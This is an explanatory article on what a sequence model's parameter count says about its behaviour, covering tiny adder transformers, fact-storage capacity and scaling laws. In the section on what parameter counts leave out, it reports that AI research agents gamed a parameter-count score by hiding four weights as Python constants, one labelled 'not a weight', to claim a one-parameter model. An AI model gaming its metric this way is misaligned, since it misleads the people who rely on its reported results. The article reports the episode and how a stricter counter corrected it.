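# What a Sequence Model's Parameters Tell Us About Its Behaviour

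## What are a model's parameters, and what counts as its behaviour?

A sequence model is a program that reads an ordered list of items, such as numbers or fragments of text, and computes an output from it. A large language model, for example, reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every fragment that might come next. Engineers choose the model's architecture, a fixed series of arithmetic operations containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training procedure then sets the parameters automatically, adjusting them a little at a time so that the model's outputs on example data improve. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and together with the architecture they determine what the model computes on any input.

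People usually describe a model by its behaviour, saying that it adds, recalls capital cities or closes brackets, rather than by listing its parameters. How the two descriptions relate is an open research problem, and some of the clearest work on it uses models so small that all their parameters would fit on a printed page.

### A recurrent network with 432 parameters

A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and keeps a running summary, the hidden state, which it overwrites at every step. A convenient example comes from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, released as test cases for people who try to explain how networks work. The network reads ten numbers and has to report the position of the second-largest. Its hidden state consists of 16 numbers, one for each of its 16 neurons, and all of them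 start at zero. Each new input changes the state by this rule:

new state = ReLU(*B* × old state + *A* × current input)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. After the tenth input, the network multiplies the final state by a third matrix, *C*, to get ten scores, one for each position. Its answer is the position with the highest score.

The parameters are the entries of the three matrices. *A* turns one input number into 16, so it has 16 entries. *B* turns 16 state values into 16 new ones, so it has 16 × 16 = 256 entries. *C* turns 16 state values into ten scores, so it has 10 × 16 = 160 entries. The design has no constant terms, so the total is 16 + 256 + 160 = 432. The network reuses *A* and *B* at every step, so a longer input would enlarge only *C*, by 16 entries for each extra position.

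### A transformer with 67 million

A transformer, the design behind most language models, keeps a separate vector (a list of numbers) for every position in the text and lets later positions use information from earlier ones. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer with four layers and tried to split its weights into parts with separate functions.

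A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from this model's fixed vocabulary of 50,277. The embedding table holds a row of 768 numbers for each token, and the model starts by looking up the rows for the tokens in the text. These rows, or vectors, then pass through the four layers. Each layer begins with attention. For every position, the model computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, and uses these weights to mix in information from them. Next, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to 768. Both steps add their output to the position's vector. At the end, the model compares the last vector with every row of the embedding table to get a score for each token, and converts the scores into probabilities.

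For the count, attention needs four matrices of 768 × 768. Two of them (query and key) set how much weight each earlier position gets, one (value) picks out the information to carry over, and one (output) writes it into the vector. That makes 4 × 589,824 = 2,359,296 parameters. The MLP needs one matrix to expand and one to compress, each with 768 × 3,072 entries, or 4,718,592 together. A layer therefore has 7,077,888 parameters and four layers have 28,311,552. The embedding table has 50,277 × 768 = 38,612,736. The total is 66,924,288, or about 67 million. (This ignores the scale factors in the normalisation steps, which are too few to alter the rounded figure.)

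More than half of this model's parameters are in a lookup table. The designers "tied" the embeddings, meaning that the model uses the same table for its input and output. A separate output table would raise the total to about 105.5 million parameters and put an even larger share of them in lookup tables, without changing the four layers.

Some large current models combine recurrent layers, which store a state of constant size, with attention layers, whose stored data grows with the length of the text. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models built mostly from a type of recurrent layer called Mamba-2, with a few attention layers. The version described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) has 550 billion parameters.

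### Total, active and non-embedding counts

There are several correct ways to count a model's parameters. The total count includes all of them, and is 67 million for the transformer above. The non-embedding count leaves out the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores, and is 28 million for the same model. One reason to leave these tables out is that their size depends on the vocabulary and the model's width, not on the number of layers.

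The choice of whether to count embedding parameters has misled people. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as training computation to the power 0.73. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at 0.50. With ten times the computation, the best model would be 5.4 times as large by Kaplan's estimate and 3.2 times as large by Hoffmann's. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces much of this difference to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's group left out embedding parameters and studied fairly small models, where embedding tables are a large share of the total. When Pearce and Song rewrote Hoffmann's fitted formula in non-embedding terms, over Kaplan's range of sizes, they got exponents between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 with total parameters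 and 0.74 without embeddings. Those models are mostly embedding table, so the effect is about as strong there as it is ever likely to be. In a very large model the two counts are nearly equal.

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has several MLPs, called experts, instead of one, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The active parameter count includes only the parameters the model uses for a given token. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) describes a simple case in which each token uses one expert per layer. If the model's width is d, each layer has 4d² attention parameters and 9d² parameters per expert. With eight experts, the layer has 4d² + 72d² = 76d² parameters, of which 13d² are active.

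OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives enough detail to reproduce its parameter counts. The larger model has 114.71 billion parameters in its experts, 0.96 billion in attention and 1.16 billion in its two token tables, for a total of 116.83 billion. Each token uses 4 of 128 experts, or about 3.58 billion expert parameters. Adding 0.96 billion for attention and about 0.58 billion for the output table gives the published active count of 5.13 billion, to within rounding. OpenAI counts the output table as active and the input table as inactive, which is defensible because the model reads only one row of the input table per token but needs every row of the output table to score the vocabulary. This is still a convention, and counting both tables as active would give 5.7 billion.

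Published parameter counts for the same model can differ because of conventions like this. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists 31.6 billion parameters, with 3.2 billion active, or 3.6 billion active "including embeddings". *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives 3.5 billion active for the same model. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) started from that model and added 32,000 tokens for Indian languages to its vocabulary. They report 31.75 billion total parameters and 3.31 billion active under NVIDIA's convention. The 172 million parameters they added are all in the token tables.

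| Model | Total | Non-embedding | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 16 neurons | 432 | 432 | 432 |
| Four-layer transformer | 67 million | 28 million | 67 million |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 19.8 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 31.6 billion | 30.9 billion | 3.2 or 3.6 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 115.7 billion | 5.1 billion |

### Values, mechanisms, behaviour

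One can describe a trained model at three levels, and the recurrent network is small enough to show all of them.

The lowest level is the parameter values. ARC numbers the neurons from zero, and neurons 2 and 4 have weights close to round numbers. At each step, neuron 2 adds the previous values of neurons 2 and 4, each with a weight of about +1, without using the current input. Neuron 4 takes the current input with a weight of about +1 and subtracts both previous values. The weights into this pair from the other 14 neurons are close to zero.

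A mechanism is a part of the computation that does an identifiable job on some inputs, and these weights implement one. Suppose the first three inputs are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. After the first, neuron 2 holds 0 and neuron 4 holds 0.5. After the second, they hold 0.5 and 0 (neuron 4 would come to 0.2 − 0.5, which is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero). After the third, they hold 0.5 and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The two always add up to the largest number so far, because neuron 2 stores the maximum from one step ago and neuron 4 stores any amount by which the newest input exceeds it. This follows from the weights, at least approximately, though it isn't obvious from a list of them.

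A model's behaviour is what it outputs over a stated set of inputs, described without reference to its internal workings. For example, this network picks the right position 95.3% of the time on sequences of ten numbers drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

The set of inputs is an essential part of that statement. If all ten numbers are negative, neurons 2 and 4 stay at about zero and carry no information. Only one sequence in 1,024 from the normal distribution is all negative, so the network could fail on every such sequence and the 95.3% would barely change. Sometimes the architecture alone allows a claim to cover more inputs. This network has no constant terms, so doubling all ten inputs doubles every score and leaves the answer the same. Its accuracy must therefore be 95.3% on normally distributed inputs of any spread, provided their mean is zero.

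Different lists of parameters can also produce the same behaviour. If we double every weight into a neuron from elsewhere in the network, halve every weight out of it to elsewhere, and leave its connection to itself alone, the outputs do not change. ARC uses this freedom to rescale neurons so that their weights are easier to read. Renumbering the neurons doesn't change the outputs either. Very many different lists of 432 numbers therefore describe the same function, and comparing two networks weight by weight can show large differences that have no effect on behaviour.

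### Measuring what a change does

Researchers usually connect a part of a model with something the model does by altering the part and observing the output. The crudest alteration is ablation, which sets a parameter or an activation (an intermediate value computed on a particular input) to zero or to its average. For example, a 67-million-parameter transformer, given an opening angle bracket, a "u", a comma and a "v", assigns the closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed two small pieces of the model's MLP matrices, that probability fell to 0.046.

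Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts real text. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is about 0.60 for a probability of 0.547 and about 3.08 for 0.046. The loss on a text is the average over its tokens, so lower is better. The transformer scores 2.71 on text held back from training, the same as a model that gave every true next token a probability of one in 15. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would score 10.8.

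An altered model can keep the same average loss and still make different predictions, better in some places and worse in others. KL divergence detects this because it compares the two models' predictions directly, without using the true token. It averages the logarithm of the original probability divided by the altered one over all possible tokens, weighting each token by its original probability. If the original model gives two tokens 0.9 and 0.1 and the altered one gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Identical predictions give zero. When Bushnaq and colleagues set all the weight matrices they studied to zero, they measured a divergence of about 67. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the altered model was probably making confident wrong predictions.

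A circuit is a subset of a model's units and connections that someone claims carries out one task. For example, the running-maximum pair consists of two of the model's 16 neurons and six of its 432 weights (two from the input and four among the two neurons). The claim that these six weights fully account for the pair's behaviour needs testing, because the weights into the pair from the rest of the network are close to zero but not exactly zero. One test is to ablate the other weights and measure what happens to the pair.

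### Two questions about a list of numbers

The number of parameters limits what a model can store and compute, but it does not determine how the model behaves. If we replace the entries of the recurrent network's three matrices with random numbers, it still has 432 parameters, but its accuracy drops to about one in ten on average, the same as guessing.

In one sense, the parameter values completely specify the model's behaviour, because anyone who has them and the architecture can run the model on any input. But running it produces answers one at a time. It does not explain why the answers are mostly right, or show where the model will go wrong on inputs nobody has tried. ARC's researchers have all 432 values and have not yet fully explained the model's 95.3% accuracy.

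## How many parameters does a behaviour need?

The number of parameters a behaviour needs depends on whether the behaviour follows a rule. There are 10^20 ordered pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, and a table of all their sums would take more than 10^21 bits. But the procedure children learn at school produces every entry, so nobody needs the table. By contrast, no procedure produces one person's birthday from other people's, so a model that correctly gives the birthdays of a million people has to store each one in its parameters.

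Researchers have measured both kinds of behaviour in small transformers and found that they need very different numbers of parameters. Ten-digit addition takes between five and a few dozen parameters, depending on who sets them and how one counts them. Storing arbitrary facts takes roughly one parameter for every two to four bits.

### The smallest transformer that adds

In early 2026 Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) to each train the smallest transformer that could add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Code returned a model with 6,080 parameters, and OpenAI's Codex returned one with 1,644. He then turned the task into a public challenge called AdderBoard.

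An entry must add at least 99% of 10,000 random pairs correctly, and the checking program also tests ten edge cases with extreme values and long chains of carries. The model must contain a self-attention layer and write the sum one digit at a time, feeding each digit back in before predicting the next. The code around the model has to be generic. An entry doesn't count if a Python loop pairs up the digits or passes the carry along, because the loop is then doing the addition.

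The board lists models trained with a general-purpose algorithm separately from models whose weights people or their agents worked out and entered directly. The second kind proves that the architecture can express addition, but not that training would ever produce a model that can add.

Entries shrank quickly on both lists. By April 2026 the smallest trained model had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-set one had 10, both with 100% accuracy. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a trained model with 57 parameters, which got all 10,010 test sums right when Zarechnev ran the challenge's checker. The model isn't on the April list, so the result is self-reported. On GitHub, where he posts as evindor, Zarechnev calls the write-up a weekend project and not a real scientific paper. He compared his model with hand-set models of 36 to 40 parameters, which were no longer the smallest by April.

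The smallest adder so far has five parameters. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an AI research agent that designed it in one eight-minute run, which cost $1.05 in model usage. According to Ganesan, the previous bests were a disputed six parameters and, under strict counting, ten. His model passes the challenge's checker with three different sets of random pairs, and he has submitted it to the leaderboard.

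### How five numbers carry a one

The five-parameter model is simple enough to follow by hand. Its input is the first number, a zero, the second number and another zero, with each number written units digit first. It outputs the sum's digits in the same order.

The model has two attention heads, which are two copies of the attention step that run in parallel. Both find their digits using a position code, a fixed pattern of values that marks each token's position. This model's code repeats every 11 tokens. Each input number takes up ten digits plus a zero, so matching digits of the two numbers are 11 places apart and have the same code.

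Head A finds the current pair of digits and averages them. Head B finds the previous pair and the digit the model has just written under it. If *s* is the sum of the previous pair and *o* is the written digit, Head B produces (*s* − *o*)/3.

That quantity shows whether to carry. If the previous column didn't overflow, its written digit is *s*, or *s* + 1 if it received a carry, so *s* − *o* is 0 or −1. If it did overflow, the written digit is ten lower, so *s* − *o* is 10 or 9. Dividing by 3 gives 0 or −1/3 without overflow and 10/3 or 3 with it. A smooth switch with its threshold at 1.5 turns these values into a carry of almost exactly 0 or 1.

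The model then scores each candidate digit *k*:

score(*k*) = cos(ω × (*a* + *b* + carry − *k*)), with ω = 2π/10

The cosine is largest when its argument is a whole number of turns, which happens when *k* equals *a* + *b* + carry or differs from it by a multiple of ten. This removes the tens without a separate mechanism.

For 58 + 67, Head A supplies 8 + 7 = 15 in the units column. Head B reads only the separating zeros, so there is no carry and 5 gets the highest score. In the tens column, Head A supplies 5 + 6 = 11. Head B has *s* = 15 and *o* = 5, so (*s* − *o*)/3 = 10/3, which produces a carry. The total is 12, so the model writes 2. In the hundreds column, both digits are 0, but *s* = 11 and *o* = 2 give 9/3, so the model carries again and writes 1. In the next column, *s* − *o* = 0 − 1, which is below the threshold, so there is no carry and the remaining digits are 0. The answer is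 125.

The five parameters are ω, the threshold (1.5ω), a factor of 2 that turns Head A's average back into a sum, and two numbers, 60 and 30, that make attention and the switch sharp. The exact values of the last two hardly matter, as long as they are large.

### What the count leaves out

Most of this adder's design lies outside its five parameters. The position code has a period of 11 because ten digits and a separator make 11, and the output uses a cosine because digits wrap round at ten. Both choices are specific to decimal addition but add nothing to the parameter count. Under the board's rules, fixed position codes don't count as parameters, as in the original transformer paper, and a weight counts once however many times the model uses it.

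Zarechnev's 57-parameter model shows how many parameters these two rules can save. It has one layer, one attention head and vectors of five numbers. The table compares the parameters he counts with the entries the same components would have if every matrix, vector and copy were written out separately.

| Component | Counted | Written out |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors for the ten digits | 3 | 20 |
| Codes for the ten digit positions | 0 | 30 |
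| Codes for special positions | 6 | 12 |
| Query and key matrices | 13 | 24 |
| Value, output and second MLP matrices | 10 | 30 |
| Attention output matrix | 10 | 25 |
| First MLP matrix | 10 | 10 |
| Normalisation weights | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 57 | 166 |

The ten digit vectors need three parameters because a formula places them at equal steps along an arc of a circle, and training sets only the radius, the starting angle and the step. The model also uses one matrix of ten numbers to pick out what attention carries over, to turn the final vector into digit scores, and as the second half of the MLP. Counting parameters this way is legitimate, because a model that has to use one matrix for three purposes is more constrained than a model with three matrices. But 57 and 166 are both fair answers to how many numbers the model works with.

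The line between parameter and architecture can also move for worse reasons. Ganesan's agents worked towards a score that stopped rising at six parameters. In the session after the five-parameter result, they "reached" one parameter in two and a half minutes by moving four of the weights into the program text as Python constants, one of them labelled "not a weight" in a comment. The model's computation was unchanged. In its final message, the agent warned that a reviewer might see the constants as hidden weights. Ganesan switched to a stricter counter that includes any constant that acts as a weight, and the count went back to five.

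Strict counting closes that loophole, but it can't settle the general problem. The period of 11 is also a constant, and the model would fail without it. The claim that addition needs five parameters therefore assumes an architecture that someone has already shaped for addition.

### What a size can express and what training finds

A hand-set model shows that some setting of the parameters produces the behaviour, but not that training will find one. Several early estimates in the challenge of how small a trained model could be were too high. Claude Code reported a sharp transition at vectors of 16 numbers. Several participants then saw accuracy collapse below about 800 parameters, and independent teams settled on vectors of seven numbers as the best choice. Later trained entries went below all of these limits, which came from the training methods in use at the time.

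Zarechnev improved reliability most by changing the training examples. Long chains of carries, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, are very rare among random pairs of numbers, so he made 80% of the early examples heavy in carries and reduced that share to zero on a fixed schedule. All three runs with this schedule learned to add at 74 parameters, compared with about one in ten at 75 parameters with his older schedule. For the 57-parameter version, he lists one random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights) that works.

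Trainability doesn't vary consistently with size either. Sharing one set of normalisation weights across the whole model failed when the vectors had six numbers but worked when they had five. Zarechnev had to retest his earlier failures at each new size, and some of the changes that had failed before then worked and reduced the parameter count.

He estimates that a learned model needs 1.43 times as many parameters as a hand-set one, based on 57 trained parameters and 40 hand-set ones. The ratio would be 5.7 with the April board's 10 parameters and 11.4 with Ganesan's five. None of these ratios isolates the effect of learning, because the hand-set models have different architectures from the trained one. A cleaner test would train the hand-set architecture from random weights. Nobody has proved that the smallest entry on either list is the smallest possible, so both numbers in the ratio could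 also still fall.

Liu's *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison, though its network has no attention and so couldn't enter the challenge. The network uses a short convolution, which combines each pair of digits with the two pairs before it. If the weights on the three pairs are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, you can tell from the combined number whether a carry is coming, and Liu estimates that about ten parameters would be enough. The smallest network he reports training successfully had 181, and its learned weights were roughly in the ratio 1:10:100.

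Liu expects the ten-parameter construction to be 99.5% accurate, since it fails only when a carry passes through two columns that each add up to nine. That looks like a per-digit accuracy. With random numbers, the failure affects about one digit in 200, but about 3.6% of ten-digit sums would contain a wrong digit. Accuracy per sum would therefore be about 96.4%, below the challenge's 99%. Whether about ten parameters are enough depends on whether accuracy is measured per digit or per sum.

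### One parameter is enough if it is long enough

Parameter counts also don't measure how precise each parameter is. In the 36-parameter entry on the board, attention falls by a factor of ten with each step back, so the model sums the digits by place value, as in a decimal number. To tell 0.9999999999 from 1, it has to keep at least ten decimal digits. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven, and the entry uses 64-bit arithmetic.

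In the limit, one parameter can do everything. Steven Piantadosi in 2018 and Laurent Boué in 2019 described a smooth formula with a single real parameter θ that fits any finite list of values between 0 and 1 as closely as one likes:

*f*(*k*) = sin²(2^(*k*τ) × arcsin √θ), for *k* = 0, 1, 2, …

The trick is easier to see in decimals. The number 0.271828 holds the three values 27, 18 and 28. Multiplying by 100 and dropping the whole part brings the second value to the front, and repeating this brings up the third. The formula does the same in binary. Multiplying by 2^τ shifts the digits τ places left, and the squared sine repeats, so the whole part has no effect. To fit a list, one applies the inverse of the squared sine to each value, writes each result to τ binary digits, joins these blocks in order and reads them as a single number. The error on each value is at most π/2^τ, or about 0.003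 when τ is 10.

A list of 1,000 values at that precision needs a θ of about 10,000 binary digits, the same storage as 313 ordinary 32-bit parameters. A standard 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, enough for five values. The formula therefore saves no storage, because it puts the whole dataset into one very long number. Its output for the next value on the list, which was not fitted, is arbitrary. The five-parameter adder uses only a few short numbers and is built to handle 10^20 different inputs.

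People who compare parameter counts assume that each parameter has a similar, limited precision. This is reasonable for real models, whose parameters usually have between 4 and 32 bits. But storing facts requires a large enough total number of bits, rather than a large enough number of parameters.

### Counting bits for facts

A fact that picks one of *M* equally likely options carries log₂ *M* bits, so *N* independent facts carry *N* log₂ *M* bits. There are *M*^*N* possible sets of answers, but parameters with *B* bits in total have only 2^*B* possible settings, each of which gives one set of answers. To be able to hold any of the sets, any model must therefore have *B* of at least *N* log₂ *M*. Experiments can measure how close training comes to using all the bits.

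Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person has a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The first five are random, and the employer determines the place of work. This comes to about 47 bits per person, not counting the name. The biographies state these facts in ordinary English with varied wording. They trained transformers on this text from scratch and used each model's predictions to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

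Models of many sizes, depths and widths stored close to 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each fact appeared 100 times. At 2 bits, a model with 100 million parameters can hold the details of roughly four million people. The ratio is steady enough that one might try to estimate a model's size from the facts it has stored. It also sets a minimum length for any complete description of those facts.

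In their tests of mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts, where each token uses 8.8% of the parameters, capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3. The total parameter count is therefore a much better guide to how many facts a model can store than the number of parameters active for each token. When each useful fact was presented 100 times, filling seven-eighths of the training text with useless material cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker in front of the useful passages, with the same architecture and number of parameters, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

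*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation in transformers trained on random tokens instead of language. The models had 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. Encoding a sequence takes all 704 bits with a model that has learned nothing, and almost none with a model that has memorised it. The reduction in bits, added up over the dataset, is the amount memorised. As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then levelled off, and the paper takes the highest value as the model's capacity.

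"How Much Do Language Models Memorize?" estimates that a model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. In a model with 6.9 million parameters, storage levelled off at 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Individual models in 16-bit precision ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter, so 3.6 is only approximate. It is also a lower bound, because a model might store more with better training.

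The two studies count different things, which probably explains much of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, though their models also had to learn the English the facts were written in. Morris and colleagues counted every bit saved, including on sequences a model only partly remembered. Training length also differed. Near capacity, Morris and colleagues' 6.9-million-parameter model would have seen each sequence more than 50,000 times.

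Both groups also tested the effect of parameter precision. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters of trained models to 8 bits and lost no capacity, but at 4 bits capacity dropped to 0.7 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues trained models in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision, which raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Trained models are far from the regime of the one-parameter formula, because they leave most of each number's bits unused for storage.

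### Does the width grow only with the logarithm?

An October 2026 result seems to break this pattern. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts with the same "subject, relation, object" form as "Paris, capital of, France". Each subject and each relation is a single token, and the model has to predict the object from those two tokens. For each number of facts *N*, they searched for the smallest width *d* (the length of the model's vectors) at which training reached 100% accuracy. They tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier studies had, and allowed up to 40,000 passes through the data.

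From 45 facts to 49,920, an increase of about 1,100 times, the required width rose only from 3.3 to 19 (averages over three runs). The best fit was:

*d* = 2.756 × ln(*N* + 80.6) − 10.09

A statistical test rejected a straight line and power laws but not this formula. The formula implies that the number of facts a model can hold grows exponentially with its width.

Most of the information in the facts must be stored in the embedding table. The largest dataset has 16,640 possible objects, so each fact carries 14 bits and the whole set about 700,000. At width 19, the attention and MLP matrices, with their constant terms and normalisation weights, have 4,617 parameters. To store the whole set, each would need to hold 152 bits, which is impossible for a 16-bit or 32-bit number. The embedding table has a row for every entity, so it grows in proportion to the number of facts. At this size it has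 about 316,000 parameters, or 99% of the total. The whole model holds 2.18 bits per parameter, very near Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

Basareh and colleagues do this calculation and find that, with every parameter included, their models hold between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter at the six largest dataset sizes, and the ratio appears to level off. They find that width grows logarithmically, but each new entity in their design also adds a row of trainable parameters, so the total number of parameters need not grow logarithmically too.

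They also ran an experiment that shows the trade. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but went from many entities with one relation to few entities with many relations, which shrank the vocabulary 48-fold. They measured the widths below, and the other figures follow from those widths.

| Entities | Relations | Width needed | Embedding table | Other parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
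| 9,216 | 1 | 6 | 55,300 | 520 | 2.2 |
| 3,072 | 3 | 15.3 | 47,100 | 3,100 | 2.1 |
| 576 | 16 | 38 | 22,500 | 17,900 | 2.1 |
| 96 | 96 | 45 | 8,600 | 25,000 | 1.8 |

As the table of entities gets smaller, the rest of the model grows to compensate, by a factor of 48 between the first row and the last, but the ratio of bits to parameters hardly changes. The ratio also changes little as layers are added. At width 8, one layer held 730 facts and sixteen layers held 4,850, far fewer than sixteen times as many. But every depth tested held between 1.9 and 2.4 bits per parameter when all parameters are counted.

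Basareh and colleagues' totals for this GPT-2-style design don't support their suggestion that language models may have much more room for knowledge than earlier estimates implied. Their test of a newer architecture, OLMo-3, leaves the question more open, because OLMo-3 held 6,240 facts at width 6, while the GPT-2 design needed a width of 14.3. That is about 2.7 bits per parameter if the OLMo-3 model has separate input and output tables, and 5.3 if it has one shared table. Two bits per parameter is a common result in these experiments, but it isn't a law.

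Training mattered here as much as it did for addition. With the same architecture and facts, the required width rose as roughly the three-quarter power of *N* when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as they say earlier work had done. The parameters outside the embedding table then had to grow faster than the number of facts.

### A square-root bound

One theoretical result also appears far better than 2 bits per parameter. According to Basareh and colleagues, Takumi Kajitsuka and Issei Sato proved in 2025 that a transformer can memorise the next token for *N* different sequences with about √*N* parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also proved that substantially fewer parameters aren't enough if the model must be able to hold any assignment of the labels 0 and 1. A million sequences would then need on the order of 1,000 parameters, whereas the measured ratios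 suggest several hundred thousand.

Counting bits reconciles the two. A million arbitrary yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so 1,000 parameters would have to hold about 1,000 bits each. The construction therefore works only if each parameter gets longer as the dataset grows, like a less extreme version of the one-parameter formula. If each parameter has a fixed precision of *b* bits, a model needs at least *N*/*b* parameters, so the number required again grows linearly with *N*.

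Basareh and colleagues compare the bound with their own models and note that the parameters outside the embedding table grow as (log *N*)², which is slower than √*N*. The bound covers all parameters, including those in the embedding table, so this slower growth doesn't beat it. Their largest model has about 321,000 parameters in total, far more than 223, the square root of 49,920.

### Facts with a rule in them

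Most real data lies between addition and a list of random facts. Basareh and colleagues also tested facts with some structure. In one dataset every relation was symmetric, like "is a sibling of", so half the facts followed from the other half. In another, one of the three relations was a combination of the other two, as "grandmother of" combines "mother of" and "parent of". From 360 facts upwards, both datasets needed smaller models than random facts did. With the less thorough tuning, all three kinds of data needed the same width. The models could have used the rules under either tuning, but they learned to do so only with the more thorough one.

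Morris and colleagues saw a related effect in models trained on ordinary web text. The models memorised small collections almost sentence by sentence, and their predictions on new text improved only once the collection held more information than the model could store. One theory they offer is that a model that can no longer store its examples separately has to share information between them, and that this shared information carries over to new text.

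## How well does a model's size predict what it does?

We can't predict what a model of a given size will do just by knowing the minimum size for a behaviour. Two models with the same number of parameters can get very different scores on the same test. But size does predict some things well, especially average loss on ordinary text.

### Average loss

Researchers predict loss with formulas called scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues published an influential one in 2020, and the form in wide use today comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 paper on a model named Chinchilla:

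loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The other five symbols are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since no model can predict text perfectly.

Suppose *E* is 1.7, *A* and *B* are both 400, α is 1/3 and β is 0.3. (These are round numbers, but fits to real models give roughly similar values.) A model with a billion parameters and ten billion tokens of training text then has a predicted loss of 1.7 + 400/1,000 + 400/1,000 = 2.5, the same loss as giving every true next token a probability of one in 12. With eight billion parameters and the same text, the middle term halves and the loss falls to 2.3. Keeping the billion parameters and using ten times as much text also gives about 2.3. With ten billion tokens,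 adding parameters can't bring the loss below 2.1, because the last term stays at 0.4. Predicting loss from a model's size therefore also requires knowing how much text it trained on.

The formula has held up better than its original constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the 2022 data from the published plots and found that the original constants didn't fit the data. The original error margins were also far too narrow. Margins that narrow would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's group probably did fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the problem to a fitting program that stopped too early and to rounding in the printed constants. Their fit agrees with the results of the two other methods in the 2022 paper.

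Researchers still use the formula, even outside language. *Large Language Model Scaling Laws for Neural Quantum States in Quantum Chemistry* (2025) applies it to networks that model molecules and mentions the dispute over the constants. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the standard fitting procedure, which runs a search from every point on a grid of starting values and keeps the best result. For five constants, the grid has 4,500 points. The procedure uses many starting points because the search can end at different constants depending on where it begins. That sensitivity is a reason to be careful with predictions far outside the range of the fitted models.

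### Do some abilities appear suddenly?

Average loss covers every kind of token, but people usually want to know whether a model can do a particular task. In 2022 Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities, which they called emergent, are missing from small models and appear abruptly past a certain size. If they are right, a smooth loss curve is little help in predicting what the next larger model will be able to do.

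Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric often creates the jump. Suppose a task has ten-digit answers, and a model's accuracy on each digit rises with size from 60% to 80% to 95%. If errors are independent, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.6% to 11% to 60%, which looks like a sudden leap on a graph even though accuracy per digit improved steadily. The choice of metric explains many of the reported jumps, but not all. According to Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Schaeffer's group found that about 8% of the tasks with sharp jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, stayed abrupt.

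Graphs in this debate usually show a single training run at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 random seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful runs rose gradually. Anyone who trained one model per size would probably see a jump at a size that depended partly on the random seeds.

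They saw the same thing in a counting task with 250 seeds. With the same data and settings, one series of models improved in a sudden jump as size increased, and another improved almost in a straight line. Each series used one seed number, but the same number gives unrelated starting weights at different sizes, so the points on each curve are independent draws.

The two groups remained when the share of correct answers was replaced with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so the metric can't be the whole explanation. Models also needed a minimum size to succeed. Successful runs first appeared at three layers in one series and at two attention heads per layer in another. But most runs succeeded only at sizes well above these minimums, so the jump in a typical graph overstates how large a model has to be to succeed.

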